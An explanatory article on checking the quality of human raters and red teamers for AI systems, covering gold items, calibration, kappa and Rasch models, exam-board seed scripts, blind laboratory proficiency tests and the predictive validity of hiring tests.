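# Checking human raters and red teamers: gold items, calibration checks and screening tests

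## What a test of a rater can and cannot show

AI developers depend on people to judge their systems. Raters are paid to judge items such as essays, images or chatbot answers, and red teamers are paid to search an AI system for faults or harmful behaviour. Developers train systems on what these people report and use similar reports to decide whether a system is accurate or safe, so mistakes in the reports can affect both the system and the decision. Employers test how well these people work, usually with items whose answers the employer already knows. Examination boards and laboratories faced the same problem with markers and analysts long before AI developers did.

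Suppose a firm has 100 applicants for a job marking chatbot replies to questions as correct or incorrect. The firm cannot check every grade. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that an employer who had the true answer for every item would not need raters. So the firm gives each applicant a handful of questions and infers from the score how well that person will grade thousands of replies whose grades nobody will check.

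### Skill, effort, consistency and honesty

The firm wants to know at least four things about an applicant. Skill is the ability to give the right grade when trying. Effort is whether the person tries, as much on the four-hundredth reply as on the first. Consistency is whether they apply the same standard across replies and weeks. Honesty is whether they report truthfully, which includes whether the grades are their own work. An applicant can have one of these and lack another. A pharmacist who skims has the skill but doesn't make the effort, and a conscientious grader who knows no chemistry will take time over chemistry answers and still grade them wrongly.

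A firm gives applicants a screening test, also called a qualification test, before admitting them to the work. The test mainly measures skill. Applicants know the job depends on it, so their results show little about how hard they will try a month later. The test also becomes less useful as item exposure, the number of people who have already seen a test item, rises, because an applicant who has seen the answers can pass without the skill.

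A gold item is an item with a known answer that the employer mixes into the ordinary work. It measures skill and effort together, so a wrong answer does not show which was lacking. It measures everyday effort only if it is a blind test, which the rater cannot tell from ordinary work. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) lists the choices an employer has to make: which items to use, how often they appear, and what score leads to exclusion. One researcher interviewed for the paper noted that gold items are of little use where workers write free text, because there is no single right answer to compare it with.

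An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will pass, such as an instruction to tick the third box. It measures only the rater's effort at that moment, so someone grading chemistry answers can easily pass it without knowing any chemistry.

In a calibration exercise, several raters judge the same items, compare their answers with an agreed standard and discuss the differences. The aim of this rater calibration is to get raters to apply one standard in the same way and to check that they still do. It mostly concerns consistency, though it also teaches some skill. Annotators for *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people judge video, each complete 30 practice items, and the researchers review wrong or doubtful answers with them before the real work starts. The researchers then inspect a random 20% of every batch. If more than 10% of the inspected answers are wrong,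 a different annotator relabels the whole batch.

Calibration can also mean probability calibration, which is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If a grader with good probability calibration reports being 80% sure of many grades, about 80% of those grades will be right. That grader may still apply a different standard from the rest of the team.

For red teamers, the nearest thing to a gold item is a planted fault, which the employer puts into a system to see whether a tester finds it. Finding it takes skill and effort. A planted fault can also give some evidence about honesty, because the employer can check a red teamer's report that a component is clean. But a red teamer who wrongly reports this may have missed the fault rather than lied. Finding the fault is evidence mainly about how well the red teamer finds faults of the same kind.

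It is otherwise hard to test a rater's honesty with any of these methods. Harvey and colleagues treat the annotator's identity as a separate source of bad data, giving the example of an AI-generated judgment in a task meant to collect human preferences. If a rater pastes each question into a chatbot and copies its answer, the rater will pass a gold item whenever the chatbot is right.

### False passes and false fails

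Even a test that measures exactly the right skill will misclassify some applicants, because luck affects scores on a short test. Suppose the firm sets ten questions with a pass mark of seven, and an applicant has the same probability *p* of getting each question right, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* right answers is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten. The probability of passing is the sum of these probabilities for *k* = 7, 8, 9 and 10. For someone who is right 60% of the time, it is 0.215 + 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.382.

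The table repeats the calculation for other applicants and for longer tests with the same 70% pass mark. The last row covers the case where half of the applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time.

| Applicant's true accuracy | 10 questions, pass mark 7 | 20 questions, pass mark 14 | 40 questions, pass mark 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.987 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 80% | 0.879 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
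| 60% | 0.382 | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| 50% (coin-flipping) | 0.172 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| Weak share of those who pass | 28% | 20% | 11% |

On the ten-question test, about 49 of the 50 strong applicants and about 19 of the 50 weak ones pass. Those 19 false passes make up 28% of the people the firm then hires. False fails are rarer, and the firm loses less than one strong applicant on average. But an applicant at 80%, who may be good enough for the job, fails about one time in eight.

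The 28% depends on who applies as well as on the test. If only 20 of the 100 applicants were strong and 80 were weak, about 20 strong and 31 weak applicants would pass, and about 61% of the new graders would be weak. To know how good its graders are, a firm therefore needs some idea of how good the applicants were, as well as its pass mark.

Doubling the test to twenty questions cuts the share of weak applicants among those who pass from 28% to 20%, and forty questions cut it to 11%. The firm could instead keep ten questions and raise the pass mark to nine, which would reduce the share to about 6% but turn away 26% of the strong applicants. A longer test passes fewer weak applicants and rejects fewer strong ones, but it takes more of everybody's time and requires more test items, which people can pass around. It does little to settle borderline cases. An applicant whose true accuracy is exactly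 70% passes a ten-question test with probability 0.65 and a forty-question test with probability 0.58.

All of these figures account only for luck. They are valid only if an applicant's accuracy on the test equals their accuracy at work, and adding questions can't ensure that.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a test gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it measures the right thing. A fifty-question grammar test might pick out the same applicants every week and still be useless for finding people who notice a wrong drug dose in a fluent reply.

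Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In the firm's mixed pool, each group's accuracy is 0.15 away from the average of 0.75, so real differences contribute a variance of 0.15², or 0.0225. On a ten-question test, luck adds an average variance of 0.0165. The reliability is therefore 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0165), or 0.58. It rises to 0.73 with twenty questions and 0.85 with forty. This calculation doesn't depend on what the questions are about, so it would be the same for a grammar test.

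When no answers are known in advance, employers commonly measure how often raters agree with each other, often correcting for chance. The correction is needed because two people who flip coins to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" will agree half the time. Agreement is evidence of reliability. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, argue that it should not be treated as evidence of validity, because raters can all misread an instruction in the same way. If every grader mistakes long replies for correct ones, for example, agreement will be high even when the grades are wrong. Several interviewees knew this but calculated agreement anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

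Another way to check reliability is to give a rater the same item twice, some time apart. This can reveal drift, a change in the rater's standard over time. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported doing this. One interviewee, asked about retesting, said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Retesting can't detect severity, a rater's stable tendency to score lower than other raters do, because a grader who always marks one point too low will give the same scores both times.

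The gold items must also be valid. Interviewees who had used gold labels warned that an unrepresentative set will systematically miss problems. For example, a set of easy arithmetic replies would miss problems with a grader who mostly sees medical replies. A missed gold item also may not be the rater's fault. Besides error and the annotator's identity, Harvey and colleagues name three other sources of trouble: instructions that do not settle the answer, items that do not contain enough information, and questions that depend on personal values. Retraining or dismissing the grader fixes none of these. The most direct evidence that a screening test is valid for hiring is its predictive validity, or how well the score predicts the quality of later work. To measure this, the firm has to check the later work as well.

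### How often researchers report testing their raters

Outsiders can judge a test only if the people who ran it describe it. Ramírez and colleagues reviewed 171 crowdsourcing experiments from 2013 to 2020, in which researchers recruited online workers through a platform. Among the papers to which each measure applied, 57.1% explicitly described checks during the task, such as gold items or attention checks, and 34.1% described training. Of the papers that used gold items, only 29.2% explained how the researchers set them up.

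*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main venues for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The researchers used a language model to extract the details and checked its accuracy on a separate set of 72 tasks that people had coded. From 2018 to 2025, papers reported training annotators for 18.7% of tasks. The share rose from 12.9% in 2018–2021 to 21.0% in 2022–2025.

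Reported screening of crowdworkers fell from 24.3% of all tasks in the earlier period to 17.9% in the later one. This had more to do with who did the work than with laxer hiring. The share of tasks done by crowdworkers alone fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, and under the coding rules, screening could be recorded only for tasks where crowdworkers might have taken part. Among tasks done by crowdworkers or a mixed group of raters, reported screening rose from about half to nearly two-thirds.

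Reports of filtering, which means discarding poor answers or poor raters afterwards, fell from 28.1% to 23.9%. This figure is less reliable than the others because two people who independently coded the same papers for filtering agreed on 66.2% of tasks. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.194, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies closer to the firm's situation, in which people judge long passages of machine-written text. They found 1,891 such papers from 2023 to 2025 and coded 284 of them by hand, all from 2024 and 2025. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgments, a category that includes training and pilot rounds. Criteria for admitting raters appeared in 14%, and filtering, for instance by attention checks, in 6%. Agreement between raters appeared in 46%.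 The coders counted any mention, however little detail it gave. Among papers that stated the number of raters, the median was three, so one careless person would be a third of the raters in a typical study.

The two surveys found very different rates of filtering, 6% for Mei and colleagues and roughly a quarter for Kunilovskaya and colleagues. This is probably partly because they sampled different kinds of papers. Mei and colleagues sampled only papers that evaluate a model's output, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues also included papers that build datasets, which they found describe their quality control more often. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also defined filtering more broadly.

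Both surveys count reports of rater checks, so neither measures how often researchers test their raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that a missing report does not show that the check was missing. Mei and colleagues conclude that researchers rarely use quality control, but their count can't establish this, since some researchers may have screened their raters and left it out for lack of space. The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones, by an unknown amount.

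Mei and colleagues did describe how they tested their own coders. During three weeks of training, each coder worked through ten papers alone, discussed the disagreements with the lead researchers and then coded five more. The coders reached 73% agreement before they started on separate batches, and one of the leads later rechecked 105 of the papers. The agreement figures rest on 155 answers per coder, many more than the firm's ten questions, but all 155 were about the same five papers.

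## Rater error and calibration in examinations and appraisal, from 1888

In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth published a study of competitive examinations, such as those for the British civil service. He wanted to know how often a candidate's result depended on which of several equally competent examiners marked the work. Edgeworth's *Problems in Probabilities* (1890) sets out the mathematics. He assumed that different examiners' marks for the same piece of work scatter around an average in a stable pattern, as repeated measurements of a length do. He took the true mark to be the average that an indefinitely large number of competent examiners would give. To test whether people's estimates behave like measurements, he asked 96 people to guess his weight. The average guess was 10 stone 11 pounds, his actual weight.

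Edgeworth's best data on marking came from two examiners who had each marked the same 400 English compositions. The average mark was 227, and the typical difference (root mean square) between the two marks for one composition was 67. One examiner also gave about 20 marks more than the other on average. Edgeworth called this constant difference a "personal equation" and removed it by subtracting its square from the square of the typical difference. That left √(67² − 20²), or about 64 marks, which is 28% of the average mark. The personal equation therefore accounted for only 9% of the squared disagreement (400 out of 4,489), and the rest varied from one composition to the next.

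Examiners disagreed less in some other subjects. The typical difference was 20% of the average mark for a piece of Latin prose that 28 examiners marked, and 15% for school papers in geometry and history. Civil service candidates also sat about ten papers, so some of the errors cancelled out in the total. But Edgeworth estimated that in one clerkship examination with 171 candidates, a different set of equally competent examiners would have replaced about seven of the 50 winners. Only 17 of the 50 had scored so well that their chance of losing a place was about 1 in 100. He assumed an error of 15% on each paper, the lowest he had observed, so the estimate is cautious.

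In 1912 and 1913 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott asked many teachers to grade the same examination papers. According to a 2016 review by Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, which *What We Know About Grading* reproduces in part, the teachers disagreed more about a mathematics paper than about the English papers, and more still about a history paper. Their grades for a single mathematics answer varied roughly as much as their grades for the whole paper. Starch and Elliott blamed the disagreement on the examiner and the method of examination rather than the subject. One paper is too few to show that mathematics is harder to mark than English, and later British figures suggest the opposite.

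Examiners also disagree with themselves. United Press Association's *Chance of Pass* (1935) reported an experiment by Philip Hartog, who directed an inquiry into examinations. Fourteen experienced examiners gave more than 40 different marks to 15 school scripts that had all received the same moderate mark from the examining authority. When the examiners marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases, or 44%. The rate would probably be lower for an ordinary batch, which includes scripts that clearly pass or fail.

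### The catalogue of rater errors

Edgeworth called an examiner's severity the personal equation. He noted that it does not change the order of the candidates when one examiner marks them all. It becomes unfair when different candidates get different examiners. In *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography of Francis Galton, the statistician Karl Pearson recalled studying the marks for London's matriculation examination. He was startled to find that examiners in history, languages and literature differed in severity far more than examiners in the sciences, and that nobody systematically corrected for the differences.

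A halo effect occurs when one impression of a person influences every score they receive. An examiner who admires a candidate's first essay may mark the second generously, and a manager who likes an employee may rate them highly for punctuality without checking. The scores then rise and fall together, which hides the person's particular strengths and weaknesses. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) says that, as a precaution, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, limits how many of a candidate's answers go to the same rater.

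Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater who gives nearly everyone 3 out of 5 will seldom be far wrong, but the scores will hardly separate good work from bad. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time, and it is unfair to whoever is rated before or after the change.

Each of these patterns can also occur without rater error. An examiner with a low average may have received weak scripts, and a candidate with uniformly high scores may be good at everything. To tell the difference, an employer needs to have several people judge the same work, or have raters judge work that already has an agreed mark.

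### Cohen's kappa

When two people judge the same work, the simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree. It can be very misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each label 100 chatbot replies as harmful or fine:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater A: fine | 4 | 90 | 94 |
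| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies. But each says "fine" 94% of the time, so they would agree on most replies even if they chose labels at random in those proportions. Both would say "harmful" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and "fine" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, for a total of 0.8872 agreement expected by chance.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

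κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is here (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. The low figure reflects a real weakness, because when one rater calls a reply harmful, the other agrees only two times in six, and the harmful replies are the ones the employer most needs to find.

Kappa depends on both the raters and how common each label is. If the same two people had agreed on 46 harmful and 46 fine replies and again disagreed on eight, four in each direction, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. So a kappa from a task where harm is rare cannot be compared directly with one from a task where it is common.

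A three-point gap between two scores for an essay is worse than a one-point gap, so ETS uses quadratic weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. McCaffrey and colleagues describe a long-running test in which monthly values had ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 between pairs of raters, and from 0.78 to 0.85 between raters and the scores experts had agreed on. Staff investigated any month outside the usual range.

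### The many-facet Rasch model

A kappa of 0.29 does not tell the employer which rater is too strict, or what score a candidate would have received from someone else. The many-facet Rasch model can help with both. Mike Linacre developed it in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It treats each score as the result of several influences, or facets, and estimates them together:

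ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds that the candidate receives score *k* rather than *k* − 1, where *P*ₖ is the probability of receiving score *k*. *B* is the candidate's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the item and *C* is the severity of the rater. *F*ₖ is the difficulty of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Each step has its own value because moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 2 to 3.

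For a candidate with an ability of 1.0, an item with a difficulty of 0.2, a step of 0.3 and a rater of average severity (*C* = 0), the right-hand side is 0.5. If the rater gives one of the two neighbouring scores, there is then a 62% chance that it is the higher one. With a severe rater (*C* = 1) marking the same work, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%.

Software finds the values of ability, difficulty, severity and step that best fit all the scores. It can then report each candidate's ability adjusted for the rater's severity. This requires overlap between raters. If one examiner marks only scripts from one school and another marks only scripts from a second, with nothing to link them, low marks at the first school could be due to a severe examiner or weak pupils.

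The correction works for a consistently severe rater because the error is the same on every script. Suppose three scripts deserve 5, 8 and 11 marks. A severe examiner who gives 3, 6 and 9 is always two marks low, and adding two restores all three. An erratic examiner might give 3, 10 and 11. The errors are −2, +2 and 0, which average zero, so the model makes no correction. Each script needs a different adjustment, which nobody could work out without already knowing the mark it deserved. Analysts can still detect the erratic examiner, because that examiner's scores lie further from the model's predictions than other raters' scores do, and can then send the scripts to somebody else.

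The model also measures severity relative to the other raters. If all the raters are too severe, the estimates won't show it unless the data include work with an independently agreed mark.

### Calibration at the examination boards

England's examination boards mark too many scripts for checking every mark to be practical, so they check examiners' marking against agreed marks for a small sample of work. In summer 2025, the four boards that award GCSEs and A levels, the main school qualifications, used about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark more than 17 million scripts, according to the regulator, Ofqual (2025).

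Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) explains how the boards prepare this sample. The senior examiners meet before marking begins, for two or three days if the marking will be on screen. They finalise the mark scheme and agree marks for practice scripts, approval scripts and seeds. Practice scripts are benchmarks that examiners learn from, approval scripts make up the qualifying test, and seeds are used during live marking.

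Examiners who train online first study the mark scheme alongside some scripts. Ofqual's *Online standardisation* (2018) describes a practice phase in which they can see the agreed mark and the reasons for it. They then mark the approval scripts. In 2013 the boards required five to ten of these, and a team leader decided whether to approve the examiner, ask for a second set or refuse. The figures for ten-question tests in the previous section suggest that a test this short will pass some weak examiners, which is one reason to keep checking after admission.

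Seeds provide that later check. They are gold items, which crowdsourcing platforms would later adopt for online work. Typically one script in twenty is a seed, and the examiner does not know which ones are. The examiner need not always match the agreed mark exactly. In an example from Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), an eight-mark question has a tolerance of one mark either way, so if the agreed mark is 6, the examiner passes with 5, 6 or 7. A one-mark question would probably have no tolerance.

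An examiner whose marks fall outside the tolerance must temporarily stop marking that question but can continue with others. A team leader reviews the examiner's work and gives feedback. If the problem recurs, the board may permanently stop the examiner from marking that question and reassign the work. In 2014, three of the boards automatically locked out an examiner who failed too many seeds, while the others treated failures as a reason to investigate. For subjective questions, two boards also had a second examiner mark 5% to 10% of the items, and a senior examiner settled any large difference. An examiner found to be wrong twice on the same question was usually stopped from marking it.

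The current system is similar. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) says that every examiner must first mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. For on-screen marking, most boards then mix in hidden seeds, which are answers with agreed marks, at random. A board may pause or stop an examiner whose mark is very different from the agreed one, and must retrain and check that person before marking resumes. It may also correct the examiner's earlier marks. The guidance sets no common number of failures for pausing or stopping an examiner.

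Going back over earlier marking is important because an examiner can make many errors before failing a seed. Suppose an examiner is outside the tolerance on one answer in ten, and one answer in twenty is a seed. Then one answer in 200 will be a failed seed. On average, the examiner will mark about 190 real answers before the first failure, and about 19 of those marks will be outside the tolerance.

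### What seeds miss

The calculation assumes that seeds are as hard to mark as ordinary answers. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), an Ofqual study, warn that a board could easily make its marking look better by choosing only straightforward seeds. If the seeds for a ten-mark question all deserve between 3 and 7, they don't show how examiners mark excellent or very poor answers. Some examiners may remember a seed from earlier feedback or from helping to set its mark. If most examiners give a seed a different mark from the agreed one, the agreed mark may be wrong.

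ETS checks its pre-scored answers for this last problem. In one programme, staff flagged any such answer on which fewer than 60% of raters gave the agreed score, and an expert reviewed it because the raters might have been wrong. Staff turned some of the borderline answers into training examples.

Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million comparisons from summer 2017, nearly all from seeds, to estimate how often candidates receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given them. The probability ranged from 0.52 for one qualification in English language and literature to 0.96 for one in mathematics, and the probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. Matching the senior examiners' grade is a strict standard, because more than one mark may be defensible for an essay and the boards' systems record only one. But all of these examiners had been trained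 and qualified, and were monitored with seeds, and almost half of candidates in the least consistent subject still received a different grade.

### Checking for drift

Seeds can show that an examiner's accuracy is falling during a marking session. A change in the standard from year to year is harder to detect, because a whole group of raters can shift together and still agree with each other.

One ETS programme checks every year whether its scoring standard has drifted. Staff select 2,000 candidates from the previous three years and mix their answers with new ones, and raters score them all without knowing which are old. Staff then compare the old answers' new average with their original score at each point on the scale. For example, if answers that originally scored 2 now average more than 2.25 or less than 1.75, staff flag the item for drift and decide whether raters need more training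 or clearer instructions. This shows that the standard has moved, but not whether the old or the new one was better.

ETS also uses repeat qualifying tests, which it calls calibration tests, to bring raters back to the agreed standard. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied how often raters need them. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The effect of calibrating raters on the first day lasted at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that testing them less often than daily was unlikely to make them less accurate. The result may not apply to new raters or to a normal mix of essays, which the study did not try to reproduce exactly.

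### Frame-of-reference training

Employers who ask managers to rate their staff face the same errors. For years, they trained managers by describing halo and leniency, the opposite of severity, and telling them to avoid both. Bernardin and Pence found in 1980 that this training could reduce halo and leniency but make ratings less accurate. The trained raters had learned to produce scores that looked right. If an employee really is good at everything, a manager who spreads the scores out to avoid a halo makes the scores less accurate.

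Frame-of-reference training teaches raters to apply the same standard for each score level. A trainer defines each quality to be rated and describes behaviour that deserves a low, average or high score. The trainees practise on recorded or written examples, and the trainer then tells them what scores experts gave and why. Examiners do much the same with practice scripts.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that frame-of-reference training improves raters' accuracy. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch and colleagues, 2012) included more studies and found a smaller effect of 0.50. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and about 69% on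 the second.

The later figure is the better guide, and it is still a substantial effect for a short course. But these experiments measured accuracy as closeness to the experts' scores, usually on prepared examples soon after the training. A manager who writes an appraisal six months later has to remember how the employee behaved and may have reasons to be generous, and the experiments provide little evidence about either problem.

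### Align the raters or model their differences

Organisations can train raters to apply the same standard, or let them differ and adjust the scores afterwards, but the two methods can interfere with each other. In 2014, Ofqual reported that exam boards usually gave examiners who marked on paper no feedback on the first sample of their marking, because the boards might later need to scale the marks. If an examiner was consistently two marks too generous, for example, a board could deduct two marks from every script. An examiner who learned of the problem halfway through would probably become stricter, and no single deduction would then be right for all the scripts. With on-screen marking, by contrast, the boards immediately told examiners who failed seeds about their errors.

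The case for statistical adjustment is that training rarely removes all differences in raters' severity, and adjustment can remove the rest without stopping the work. Dawid and Skene extended the idea in 1979 to raters who sort items into categories. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the American scoring company Measurement Incorporated, accepts statistical adjustment as a way to keep scores comparable but gives priority to checking raters against pre-scored answers.

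That order of priority seems right where raters are erratic. In Edgeworth's English compositions, a perfect correction for severity would have reduced the typical difference between examiners only from 67 marks to 64. Averaging the marks of two independent examiners would have done much more, cutting the random part of the error by 29%, at twice the cost. These figures come from one pair of examiners, who may not be typical. Adjustment would achieve more where raters are steady but differ widely in severity.

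Training raters or rewriting their instructions can reduce both kinds of error, but either can also produce agreement on the wrong standard. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a scoring guide that awarded 3 points for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised guide called only for "the required concept" and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement by up to 30%, and the Center for Assessment says they did not make the scores less valid. But raters using the revised guide can no longer reward thoroughness. If thoroughness was part of what the test was meant to measure, the revision would have made the scores less valid while raising agreement, and neither kappa nor the Rasch model would reveal this.

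The boards' practice in 2014 suggests when to scale a rater's marks and when to have the work marked again. The boards scaled the marks of examiners who were consistently severe or lenient. If they doubted that an examiner was consistent enough for scaling, a senior examiner re-marked a sample of that examiner's scripts. If the original marking proved unreliable, the board had all of the examiner's scripts re-marked.

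## Whether test results predict ordinary work, 1970s to 2022

Examination boards hide their seed scripts because examiners might take more care over work that they know somebody will check. Laboratory studies show how much difference this can make. From a single batch, an inspector sends a laboratory some samples labelled as a test and others disguised as ordinary specimens, then compares the results. Laboratories call the labelled version a declared or open test and the disguised version a blind test.

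### Declared and blind tests in laboratories

In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone described a blind test of 13 laboratories that screened urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared samples as if they came from patients. The share of drug-containing samples that a laboratory missed ranged from 0% to 100% for cocaine and from 11% to 94% for barbiturates. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

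Earlier studies had compared open and blind tests directly. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, summarise two from the 1970s, one of 24 drug-testing laboratories and one of 10. In both, laboratories missed more drugs when they did not know they were being tested. False positives were more common in the blind tests in one study and less common in the other. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, also found more apparent misses on blind samples at 50 commercial laboratories, but they had serious difficulty running the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones.

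A later study of lead in blood gives a cleaner comparison, because laboratories received the same material both as declared test samples and in disguise. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent samples to as many as 42 certified laboratories. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. By this standard, the laboratories got 4.5% of the declared samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

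In the study's first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on the declared and blind tests. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences clinically insignificant. That may be right for the typical laboratory, but seven of the 22 passed the declared test and would have failed the blind one, which required 80% acceptable results.

*National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a similar pilot study by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Twelve clients hid test samples of dust and paint in their ordinary shipments to accredited laboratories. All the laboratories had recently reported acceptable results on declared samples from the same batches. On the disguised samples, 29 results, or about 11%, fell outside the acceptable range. Each laboratory had analysed only one declared sample of each type, so some may have passed the declared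 test by luck.

Extra care on declared tests explains part of the gap between declared and blind results. Mejia and colleagues cite research in which forensic examiners spent more time on tests than on routine cases. The gap also arises because a blind test covers more of the work. Some of the most extreme results in the EPA study were wrong because the laboratory had reported an invalid figure, which a client would still have relied on.

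### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Few crime laboratories use blind tests. According to Mejia and colleagues, more than 20% of American forensic laboratories reported using them in 2002, but only 10% did in 2009 and 2014. Brooks (2023), in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*, reports that 11% used blind tests in 2020 and 98% used declared tests. A blind test needs convincing evidence, convincing paperwork and a police force willing to submit both. Laboratory managers also worry about the consequences of a published failure. Besides realism, the main argument for blind tests is that they are one of the few ways to detect deliberate misconduct.

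The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015 and aims to submit tests equal to about 5% of its casework. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain how the laboratory's quality staff invent a suspect, obtain a police case number and send the evidence through the police property room. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 samples. Analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Excluding 40 firearms checks that the examiners knew about, analysts recognised about 6%.

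Analysts recognised the tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed it was a test, although she had never examined that gun. The centre gives analysts a gift card for each test they spot and charges them $1 for each wrong guess, so that they report their suspicions and the staff can disguise the tests better. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also made analysts unusually alert to tests.

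The programme found a fault that a declared test of chemical analysis would probably have missed. The form sent with a drug sample had the box for a fingerprint examination ticked, but both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked the request. The centre then added another check of the forms.

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, reported 51 blind cases in which examiners at Houston's forensic science centre decided whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 determinations (40.3%), including 74% of the comparisons where the guns were different. The centre had deliberately chosen hard items and counted a justified "inconclusive" as satisfactory. An employer whose raters can answer "unsure" must also decide how to score those answers,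 and should report them separately from right and wrong ones.

A declared test can understate how well people do in ordinary work. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on a widely used firearms test are usually 1% or less, partly because the test is easy. But in 2023 the provider issued a test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the reference gun. Excluding one easy comparison, examiners wrongly declared a match 19.2% of the time. Some had assumed that a test must contain at least one match. Examiners can have similar expectations in real cases, but this one came from knowing that it was a test.

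### Predictive validity in hiring

A firm can hide tests among an employee's ordinary work, but it has to screen applicants before they have done any work for it. It therefore depends on the predictive validity of its screening test, which researchers usually measure as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, most often as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means the score doesn't help forecast performance, and 1 means it forecasts performance perfectly.

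For years the standard figures for how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined the evidence and reached lower estimates. Hiring methods include work-sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the job, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a guide.

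| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

If scores and performance both follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.33 means that about 61% of the applicants in the top half of the test will also be in the top half for performance. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the older correlation of 0.54 would give 68%. A work sample is therefore useful to a firm with many applicants, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

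Most of the argument over these numbers concerns range restriction. An employer can observe the job performance only of people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will be close together, and the correlation between score and performance will be lower than among all the applicants. The usual formula is:

*r*ₕ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *r*ₕ the correlation among those hired. The ratio *u* is the standard deviation of test scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Suppose *r* is 0.50 and the firm hires the top half of applicants on the test. Then *u* is about 0.60 and *r*ₕ is only 0.33, so a manager who judged the test by *r*ₕ would underrate it. A researcher who knows *u* can reverse the calculation and recover 0.50.

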